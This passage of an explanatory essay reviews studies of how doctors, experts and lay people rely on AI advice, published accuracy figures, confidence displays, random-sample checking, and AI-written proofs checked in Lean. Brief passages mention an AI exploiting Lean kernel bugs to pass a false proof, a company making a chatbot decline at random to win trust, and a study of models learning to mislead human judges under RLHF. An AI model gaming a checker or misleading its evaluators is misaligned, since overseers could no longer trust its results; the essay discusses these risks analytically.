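| Answers scored as correct | 80% | 66% |
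| Rejections that were justified | 64% | 34% |

Radiologists noticed about half of the wrong diagnoses, and the other doctors noticed about 38%. Gaube and colleagues scored any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the doctor proposed instead, so the doctors who noticed an error will not all have found the right diagnosis.

Specialist knowledge also kept radiologists from rejecting good advice. When radiologists overruled the advisor, they were right to do so about two times in three, compared with about one time in three for the other doctors. The advice was right in six of the eight cases, so a doctor who accepted all of it would have scored 75%. The radiologists scored slightly higher than that. The other doctors scored clearly lower, so trying to judge the advice made them less accurate.

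The doctors could not have discovered this from how often they disagreed with the advisor. If they had assumed that every diagnosis they accepted was right and every one they rejected was wrong, the advisor would have seemed about 80% accurate to the radiologists and 72% accurate to the non-specialists, both close to the true 75%. The non-specialists' estimate would have been close because they accepted almost as many wrong diagnoses as they rejected correct ones. Their average trust could therefore have matched the advisor's accuracy even though they trusted some wrong diagnoses and doubted some correct ones.

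Gaube and colleagues conclude that some doctors are consistently susceptible to bad advice, including many who did well overall. The evidence for this is thin, because each doctor saw only two wrong diagnoses. If every radiologist had been 50% likely to notice each one, 25% would have rejected both and 25% neither, which is close to what happened. That would also explain why none of the measured traits, such as years of experience or attitude to AI, predicted who was susceptible.

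The study also had no group that worked without advice. Some doctors who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone, so the 50% and 38% don't measure how much harm the advice did.

### How much experience helps

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced.

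Patients have less medical knowledge than any of these doctors. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors used an AI system that diagnosed skin conditions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), gives the results for explanations written by a language model. Lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

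Orson Xu, who led the study, attributes the difference to what people can compare an explanation with. A doctor can check it against what she already knows about rashes and moles, while a lay person has little to check it against and so treats the explanation itself as part of the evidence. Knowledge also helps over time, because the more often a person's own answers are right, the more she can learn about an advisor from how often it agrees with her.

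The doctors in Xu's study lost some of this protection and became more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, doctors always saw the advice first, which may have made its errors harder to notice.

General training in the weaknesses of AI is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. If the errors affected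 only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large. The doctors had learned in the course that some answers would be wrong, but they still had to work out which ones.

### Hiding the predictions that are likely to be wrong

If doctors miss many errors, a designer could have the AI withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in the United States. The clinicians chose treatments for patients in written cases, based on real records of people admitted to hospital with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition.

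Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six more with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers chose which predictions to hide by looking up the patients' real diagnoses, which an ordinary system can't do. This was therefore close to the best case for hiding wrong predictions, although they also hid a few correct ones to make the test more realistic.

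The table shows the results for the conditions on which the AI's predictions were wrong or hidden.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated among patients who needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated among patients who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the unnecessary treatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, or may have concentrated on the conditions for which they did see a prediction.

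Longer training seemed to reduce the harm from wrong predictions. These predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 points among doctors, who train for longer. But withholding the predictions restored 13 points for the first group and only 2 for the doctors. These differences may be due to chance, because Jabbour and colleagues had too few people in each group to test them.

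### Cases that are hard for the experts too

Expertise gives the least protection on cases that experts also find difficult. One of Gaube and colleagues' X-rays showed a hernia, a broken rib and air that had leaked around the top of a lung. The overlapping ribs could look like a nodule, and both radiologists and non-specialists did poorly on it even when the advice was right. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two other X-rays, where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas that radiologists are known to overlook. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave only correct advice in a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, and one X-ray was still much harder than the rest for both groups. Marks showing where to look seemed to help even the radiologists on that X-ray, though only the non-specialists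 clearly benefited across all the cases.

An AI system may also find the same cases hard. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions and could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, an assistant that cites medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

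CORA was wrong on 92 of the 736 occasions when a doctor consulted it. Doctors were right 71% of the time overall, so if their mistakes had been unrelated to CORA's, they would have started with the right answer on about 65 of those 92 occasions. They did so on only 48. Some questions may have been harder for everyone, and the doctors and CORA may also have shared some mistakes because they had learned from similar textbooks. The figures can't separate these explanations. Either way, a doctor's own answer is a poorer check on the AI than her overall accuracy suggests.

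The doctors then kept their right answer on 31 of the 48 occasions, or about a third of all the occasions when CORA was wrong. They kept it 23 times out of 25 when they thought that none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The citations may have persuaded them, but doctors who were already starting to accept CORA's answer may also have been more inclined to find support for it.

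The doctors also underused CORA's correct advice, switching to its answer only 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right. Their final answers were right 83% of the time, compared with 87.5% for CORA's, so on average they would have done better by copying all of its answers.

### Experts who turn down good advice

Studies of doctors with chatbots often find that the chatbot alone does better than the doctor who uses it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had a language model and their usual references with doctors who had only the references. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, the 50 doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

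The doctors may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked the model unhelpful questions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested closer ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, the clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion first or second, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

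Wolczynski and colleagues directly measured how often people took an AI's advice in a personal finance experiment with 455 participants. Participants made eight decisions, such as which credit card to choose, and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Each question had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them. On the last two questions, it recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. The 30% of participants who rated their financial skills highest switched to that option 38% of the time, while the rest switched 73% of the time.

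Rejecting this advice was often harmless, because someone who had already picked one good option lost nothing by ignoring the other. But the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for whether people's first choice had been good. The study also relied on participants' own ratings of their expertise. In Jones and colleagues' study, self-rated experts resisted a misleading chatbot no better than others did, so this kind of confidence can make people reject good advice without helping them notice bad advice.

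In a study by Wolczynski and colleagues, some participants used an AI that withheld its advice on two of the earlier questions. They had been told it would give advice when its input was likely to help, but the software chose the two questions at random. Self-rated experts whose AI had withheld advice later followed its advice 53% of the time, compared with 38% for other self-rated experts. Among the remaining participants, the rate was 68% with the withholding AI and 73% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found signs that the experts were less worn out because they had less advice to weigh. The advice was equally good in both versions.

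A person who overrates her own competence can rely too little on an AI even if her trust in it is perfectly calibrated. If she knows that a system is right 80% of the time and believes that she is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, it makes sense to her to overrule it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports this pattern in an experiment with 249 people who answered logic questions with an AI's help. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than the others did.

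He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial that showed the correct answers to practice questions and explained why wrong choices were wrong. The tutorial helped people judge their own ability more accurately. Those who had overrated themselves then seemed to use the AI's advice better, but those who had underrated themselves used it worse and their accuracy fell. He and colleagues suggest that people who learned they were better than they thought may have concluded they were also better than the AI. Outcome feedback on people's own answers can therefore mislead them if they don't get equally good information about the advisor's answers.

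Experts can also accept one kind of AI advice and reject another. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* describes four studies of professionals who assess investments. AI advice changed their evaluations when it was against an investment but not when it was in favour. Advice from people didn't produce this difference. The professionals thought an AI could spot a failing on explicit criteria, and that one such failing was reason enough to say no. They thought recognising a good investment also took judgment that can't be written down, which they doubted the AI had.

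This habit could also give the experts selective feedback, because they would mostly see results for investments they already favoured, just as the doctor learns only from the biopsies she orders.

### Where the expertise came from

Expertise can substitute for outcome feedback mainly because the expert received feedback earlier. In their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when this is so, starting from opposite positions. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options, while much of Kahneman's research was about errors of intuition.

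They agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if her field contains cues that reliably predict what happens next and she has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, because the signs were real and the nurses had seen many sick babies. A stock trader may have just as many years of practice, but if public information contained a reliable sign that a share would rise, the price would already reflect it.

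People can't tell from their confidence whether the two conditions hold. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he stayed just as confident about each new candidate.

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted professions by how well experienced members performed. Livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots did well, while stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers did poorly. Doctors, nurses and auditors appeared in both groups, because they were expert at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think that most professions are like this, and that people find it hard to tell where their own skill ends.

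An expert who learned without feedback may also underrate an AI system, as the overconfident birdwatcher underrated her app. Suppose an admissions officer is right about 55% of applicants but believes she is right about 80%. She judges a program by how often it agrees with her, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. A program that is right 75% of the time will then seem to her hardly better than a coin toss.

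This matters most in fields where programs tend to do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a comparison of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which simple formulas predicted better than professionals in about half the studies and worse in only eight. They argue that formulas do better where the cues are weak, because a formula can detect those cues and use them the same way every time. Professionals in such fields have had little chance to learn how often they are wrong, so they may be the least willing to defer to a program.

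People who didn't see the outcomes can still learn from others who did. Researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses about particular cases, listed the signs the nurses had used, and turned the list into a course for new nurses. In training, a radiologist likewise learns what other doctors found out from operations and autopsies. But for any kind of finding, she can ask how she or her teachers would have learned that they had missed it. If they missed a small shadow behind a patient's heart and the patient never had another scan, they probably wouldn't have found out.

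## Accuracy figures and track records shown to users

Users who never see whether an AI's answers were right can rely on accuracy figures measured by someone else. Developers test a model on questions with known answers and publish the share it got right. If a chatbot got 90 of 100 test questions right, and a user's own questions are of the same kind, she can start with a Beta(90,10) distribution for its accuracy, which has a mean of 90%. Researchers have studied how people use such figures since at least 2019, when the models were usually small programs that made a single kind of prediction.

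### A stated figure, then a score

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three experiments, registering their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants recruited online made 40 predictions with a model's help, in the same kind of speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later used. After the first 20, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's, but not which answers had been right.

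In the first experiment, 1,994 people read that the model's accuracy on a large set of past cases was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or read no figure. All of them saw the same predictions, and after the first 20 they were told that the model had got 80% of those right. Before seeing that score, people who had read 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the rest, while those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read nothing. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before they saw the score, and 1.4% afterward. The differences that remained were mostly between people who had read 60% and people who had read 90% or more. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

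It was reasonable for users to keep giving the stated figure some weight. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 answers right about 13% of the time, so a score of 16 is weak evidence against the 90% figure. How far a user should lower her estimate depends on how closely she thinks the developer's cases resemble hers. Her estimate should fall only to 89.6% if she counts the 90% as 500 cases just like her own, but to 83% if she gives it the weight of ten cases.

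The second experiment (757 people) used stated accuracy figures of 60% and 90%, with a model that scored either 55% or 100% on the first half. After a score of 100%, people still relied more on the model when its stated figure was higher. After 55%, the stated figure made no detectable difference. That also makes sense, because a model that is right 90% of the time would score 55% or lower on 20 questions only about six times in 100,000, so the 90% figure didn't apply to these cases.

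In the third experiment (1,042 people), models that had scored 55%, 80% or 100% gave identical predictions in the second half, and people relied more on the models with higher scores. This time the stated figures were 50% and 90%, and they made a difference even when the model had scored 55%. Yin and colleagues think the wider gap between the two figures explains why. Two years later, Lu and Yin ran an experiment with a single overall score and also found that people relied more on the model with the higher score.

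### Explaining what 75% means

A figure can change reliance only if it differs from what people would have assumed. In the first experiment, people without a figure behaved as if they had read 60% or 70%, so a stated accuracy of 75% should make little difference, and in a later experiment it made none. In that experiment, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications with an AI system's advice. Some saw only the advice, some also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third group read both the figure and an analogy, for example that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

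Neither the figure nor the analogies changed how much people relied on the system. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so copying it every time would have scored 70%. People who saw only the advice scored 54%, those who also read the figure 55%, and those who read both the figure and an analogy 48%. The drop to 48% is probably not due to chance. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies drew attention to the possibility of error. One participant said she usually found weather forecasts wrong, so she thought the same of the system. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw analogies from several subjects, and these didn't improve reliance either.

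He and colleagues conclude that people probably understood the 75% accuracy figure but overestimated their own ability. Twenty people who had tried the task without advice got only 43% of the yes-or-no questions right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Explaining the 75% figure better won't help someone who believes she is more accurate than that.

### Confidence in each answer

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every answer, but many models can also give a probability for each prediction. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 people the speed-dating task with three indicators at once. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, the score after the first 20 questions was 55% or 95%, and the model's confidence was either low throughout (50 to 80%) or high throughout (80 to 100%).

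The table shows how much each indicator changed people's trust and reliance in the second half, in standard deviations.

| | Belief that the model's predictions were right | How often people switched to its answer | Rating of their own trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of low confidence | +0.56 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | +0.27 | +0.19 | +0.10 (could be chance) |
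| Score of 95% instead of 55% | +0.45 | +0.75 | +0.77 |

People believed confident predictions more, but didn't follow them more. One possible reason, according to Rechkemmer and Yin, is that people switch only when their belief passes a threshold. When a participant and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so she should switch only if she thinks the model's answer is more than 50% likely. In the first half, high confidence raised people's belief by about 7 points when the model was performing poorly. A rise from 35% to 42%, for example, would not be enough for her to switch. Another possibility is that participants, who rated each prediction on the same scale as the model's confidence, simply stayed near the number on the screen.

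Ignoring the confidence scores may not have been a mistake. The models gave the same answers in the second half and got 80% of them right, so low scores understated their accuracy and high scores overstated it. For three of the four models, the scores were only weakly related to whether a prediction was correct.

The design also leaves out the main use of confidence scores, which is to help users tell a model's good answers from its bad ones. Each participant saw scores from only one range, so the experiment can't show whether the same person would follow the model at 95% and overrule it at 55%. Rechkemmer and Yin cite a study by Zhang and others in which people followed a model more when its confidence was high. In that kind of study, the scores vary from one answer to the next, which gives people a reason to look at them.

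### The user's own score beside the model's

People's reliance on a model depends on how its accuracy compares with their own, so a display could show both figures. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, people followed the model more after seeing its score, even when they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw it score only 80%. If they had compared only the stated figure with the score, they should have followed it less. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model.

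This analysis was exploratory, and every participant saw their own score and the model's, so it cannot isolate the effect of seeing one's own score. People might also follow a model more in the second half because they are tired. But tiredness alone would also have affected people in the second experiment who had scored below 55%, and they did not clearly follow the model more after it scored 55% against a stated accuracy of 90%.

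Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues tested a running comparison between users' profits and an algorithm's in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a 2024 conference paper. Participants managed an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. For 30 days an algorithm recommended an order. Its orders were good on average but often looked wrong afterwards, because even the best order leaves unsold loaves on a slow day. One group saw the algorithm's total profit so far next to their own. These totals even out the good and bad days.

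Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm. People who saw the running totals said they trusted it more, but they adopted its orders only slightly more often than people who saw only the recommendations (48% of the time versus 45%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers recruited the group with running totals four months after the others, so even the higher trust might partly reflect different participants. Explaining step by step how the algorithm worked reduced adoption to 40%, perhaps because people felt able to do the calculation themselves.

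Yin and colleagues recommend asking people to make some predictions of their own before they use a model, so that they know how good their own predictions are. Tse and colleagues' stock forecasters did this, and it helped them resist the bad algorithm, but it also made them use the good one less.

### The same run of successes from an AI, a person or dice

A track record can also be a list of recent hits and misses, like the results a tipster posts online. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested whether people read such a list differently depending on who supposedly produced it. Their preregistered experiment had 900 participants, and they analysed 810 after dropping the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 series of eight successes and failures and decided each time whether to count on the next result being a success.

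Some participants read that the results were a language model's predictions of whether share prices would rise or fall. Others read that the results came from a person making the same predictions, or from dice rolled against a fixed but unknown threshold. The 24 series were the same for everyone, half with five or six successes and the rest with two or three.

People counted on another success about 80% of the time after a mostly successful series and a little over 20% after a mostly unsuccessful one when the supposed source was an AI or a person. With dice, the figures were about 65% and 40%. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", because reactions to its record fell between those to a person's and those to dice. The gap between AI and dice is clear, but the one between AI and people is small, and only one of their two statistical tests detected it.

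When the successes in a series of dice rolls came late, people were about 14 points less likely to expect another, as though a failure were due (the gambler's fallacy). For AI and human predictions, the order of successes made little difference on average.

By Bayes' rule, the dice record deserved more weight than people gave it. Suppose a roll succeeds if it exceeds a threshold, and every threshold from one to six is equally likely. After six successes in eight rolls, the threshold is probably low, and the chance of another success is about 70%. After two successes it is about 30%. The record of share predictions deserved less weight, yet people reacted to it most strongly, though it was probably the least informative. Hardly anyone can predict a share's next daily move much better than a coin flip, and coin flips would get at least six out of eight right about one time in seven.

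Herold and colleagues had also hand-picked the 24 series from a larger collection. Many of those series had occurred more than once, followed by a success on one occasion and a failure on another.

*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts, and systems that combine an algorithm with a person's judgment. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't use their advice more. When they read how accurate a source was, they used all three kinds more, and the more accurate sources most, whatever their type. The experiment offers little support for the idea that a good record helps an AI more than a person. In Jones and colleagues' study, however, a perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisors, who argued poorly.

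### Chatbots that express doubt or decline to answer

A chatbot can put its confidence into words or refuse to answer when it is unsure. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and others, which found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" could reduce over-reliance when people were looking up information. Other studies found that refusals on safety grounds frustrated people. None of this earlier work measured whether people followed the chatbot's advice on later questions.

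A chatbot's expressions of doubt are useful to the extent that they appear on its wrong answers. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 answers right and expresses doubt about 25, including 15 of its 20 mistakes. A user who checks only those 25 finds three-quarters of the mistakes, and 93% of the answers she leaves unchecked are right. If the chatbot had expressed doubt at random, checking 25 answers would find about five mistakes, and about 80% of the unchecked answers would be right.

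Withholding advice can change people's behaviour even when it carries no information. In Wolczynski and colleagues' finance experiment, the AI withheld advice at random, but self-rated experts followed its later advice more than experts whose AI always advised. The difference arose because the second group became less likely to follow advice. On questions where these experts had first chosen a poor option, the two groups took the advice about equally often at the start (61% and 57%). Later, the rates were 67% with the AI that sometimes withheld advice and 41% with the one that always advised, though these figures rest on only 182 answers.

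The AI's silences didn't raise these experts' confidence in the advice it did give, so the experts don't seem to have taken them as a sign of accuracy. A company could therefore get experts to follow its chatbot more by making it decline now and then, without improving its answers. Users can't tell such a chatbot from one that declines for good reasons unless they learn how some cases turned out.

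### Why a true figure can mislead

In their first experiment, Yin and colleagues showed participants true accuracy figures. They built four models, tested each on the same 500 people, and measured accuracies of 60%, 70%, 90% and 95%. They then chose 40 cases on which all four models made identical predictions, so participants saw the same answers whichever figure they read. None of the figures gave the share of correct answers in the first half of those cases. Participants who read the highest figures followed the answers most.

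A published accuracy figure may be higher than the accuracy a user gets, because the user's questions may be harder than those on the test. In a study by He and colleagues, participants were right 83% of the time on the easiest loan application and 16% of the time on the hardest. If the test questions are available online, they may also have been in the model's training data, and its score will then overstate its accuracy on new questions.

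Suppose chatbot A gets 95% of easy questions about tenancy law right and 45% of hard ones, while chatbot B gets 85% and 75%. An easy question might be how much notice a landlord has to give, and a hard one whether a clause in an unusual lease is valid. The publisher's test is nine-tenths easy questions, so:

A's published accuracy = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The tenant can look up most of the easy answers herself, so only 40% of the questions she asks are easy. A's accuracy on her questions is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45%, or 65%.

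| Share of easy questions | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 85% |
| 90% (the published test) | 90% | 84% |
| 40% (the tenant's questions) | 65% | 79% |
| 0% | 45% | 75% |

If she goes by the published figures, she will pick A, which is 14 points worse than B on her questions. A is better only for people whose questions are more than 75% easy. Users could see this if the published figures were separated into easy and hard questions instead of combined into a single average.

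A test can also leave out the conditions that make a chatbot fail in use. The four chatbots in Naveed and Fain's study did equally well on a general-knowledge test, but differed widely in how often they ended up with the right answer when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong one.

Publishers also choose which results to show. Rechkemmer and Yin described the same model as 60% accurate to some participants and 90% accurate to others, and note that a developer could support either figure by testing on different data. Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the figure even when the tests are equally hard. Suppose a company runs ten 100-question tests on a chatbot whose true accuracy is 80% on all of them. The scores will vary by chance by about four points either way, and the best of the ten will on average be about 86%. If the company publishes only that score, it reports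 a real result that overstates the chatbot's accuracy by about six points.

### Checking a random sample

A user can avoid these problems by testing the chatbot on her own questions. If its error rate is e, the chance that n answers in a row are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of 60 right answers in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So if she checks 60 answers and finds no mistakes, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. For any number of checks without a mistake, the rule of thumb is:

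highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of answers checked

Small samples are weaker evidence of a model's accuracy than people tend to assume. In Yin and colleagues' second experiment, some participants saw the model get 20 out of 20 right, which shows only that its error rate is probably below about 14%. After a perfect run of eight, the length of the series in Herold and colleagues' experiment, error rates of up to about 31% would still be plausible.

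If she finds one mistake, she needs 93 checks in all to support an error rate under 5%, and if she finds two, 124. She should settle the number in advance, because if she starts a new count after every mistake, even a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time will eventually give her 60 right answers in a row.

She also has to choose the answers at random. She will find more mistakes than average if she checks the ones that look odd, and probably fewer if she checks the ones that are quick to look up. She could roll a die after each answer and check it whenever she rolls a six, which would give her about 60 checks over 360 questions. At five minutes each, the checks would take five hours. That may be worthwhile for someone who uses a chatbot at work every day, but a tenant with one question about her lease would do better to spend the time checking that answer.

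The rule assumes that her checks catch every mistake. If they catch only half, 60 checks that find no mistakes support an error rate below 10%. The result is also an average across her own questions, so it can hide weak areas, as a publisher's average does. If half of the 60 checks were about tenancy law and half about tax, she can say only that the chatbot is wrong less than about 10% of the time on either subject, because she has just 30 checks for each. She has to start again when the company replaces the model.

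## AI-written proofs that their readers cannot easily check

Checking a random sample of answers helps only if someone can tell which are right. In 2026, AI systems produced many proofs that even specialists struggled to follow.

One such proof concerns the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that joins every point in a network, such as the cables between a group of towns. Computer scientists had long had one algorithm that ran in time almost proportional to the size of the network, and another that was exactly proportional but relied on random choices. For decades nobody found one that was exactly proportional without randomness. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one in November in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a post on his computer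 science blog, quotes their statement that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it.

Readers can trust this result much as they would trust any other paper, because three experts worked through the argument. Running the algorithm on a few networks would not replace their check, since it would show only that the algorithm worked on those networks.

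Other results came without such help. In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. One of them settled the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a roughly optimal solution is infeasible to compute. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. To find two of its central claims, she relied on Astra, one of OpenAI's own models, which pieced them together from all over the paper.

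### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians normally trust a new proof because other mathematicians have read it. A referee makes sure that each step follows from the earlier ones, and asks the author about any gap she can't fill herself. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer do this part of the work:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean. For the spanning tree result, they would have to define a network, a tree, its cost, and what counts as one step of an algorithm.
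2. A person or an AI system writes the proof in Lean, leaving no gaps.
3. Lean translates the proof into elementary inferences. A small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms or from something already proved.
4. If any inference fails, the kernel rejects the proof. If they all pass, Lean can list the axioms that the proof used, so a reader can see whether it relies on an extra assumption.

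The author's reputation and the eloquence of the argument don't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof. The chatbot in Jones and colleagues' experiments could persuade students to give up correct answers about physics, but its persuasiveness would not have made the kernel accept a false step. In effect, Lean gives outcome feedback on a proof without anyone having to understand it.

An AI-written proof can be too long for a person to read. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof has 17.4 million lines. Someone reading one line a second, without sleeping, would need about 200 days to finish it.

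### What the checker leaves to people

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Lean's main mathematical library, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. These conventions are convenient and well known, but a careless author could use them to prove something that sounds impressive and means little. A theorem can also be true only because nothing fits its definitions. If an author defines "network" so strictly that no network qualifies, every claim about all networks becomes true, including the claim that an algorithm finds their minimum spanning trees instantly.

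Some theorem statements are easier to check than others. Stating the ordinary Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines of Lean, and the definitions come from a library that many mathematicians use. A claim about an algorithm's speed needs more care, because the author has to define what counts as a step. If sorting a million numbers counted as one step, the theorem might be true but useless. Even so, reading the statement and its definitions is far less work than reading the proof, and specialists can do it independently. Readers outside the field can't check the statement themselves, so they still have to trust the specialists.

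A written paper and its Lean proof can also differ. In October, OpenAI published an algorithm that disproves the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for a certain logic puzzle must be. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow notes that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper does. Lean therefore confirms that the hypothesis is false, but not the paper's stronger bound.

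The checker itself may also have faults. Aaronson mentions that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false. He sees no sign that this has happened. Running the same proof through a second kernel, written by other people, would catch a proof that exploits a bug found only in the first.

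Aaronson also notes that by late November, none of the AI results with Lean proofs had needed retracting, while several without them had. That is good evidence, although people retract only the errors that somebody notices, and few people have read these proofs. Still, the retractions of other results show that people were looking for mistakes and finding them.

### Authors who may not understand their own papers

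The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had to decide what to do about papers that their own authors may not understand. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them, and that people who do this probably couldn't answer questions about their results. The committee also feared that it would have too many papers to discuss properly. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800, and it expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665.

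The STOC 2027 call for papers allows each author to appear, under their own name, on at most five submissions, all of which are public. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. All listed authors must be human and take full responsibility for the contents. Their proofs must let others verify the main claims in full, and the committee may reject a paper without review if its central ideas are too hard to find.

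Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, they may use AI to prepare the slides, but an author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

Neither the video nor the limit of five papers shows that a proof is correct. The video tests whether a person understands the paper well enough to explain it, which helps reviewers because an author who understands a proof has probably checked it. But the test is fairly weak, because an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote. The committee worried about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but a recording doesn't let reviewers ask any. The committee calls all these rules experiments.

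### Training a model on people's approval

For most questions people ask chatbots, no program can check the answer the way Lean checks a proof. Developers often train models to produce answers that human judges approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when the judges can't fully check the answers.

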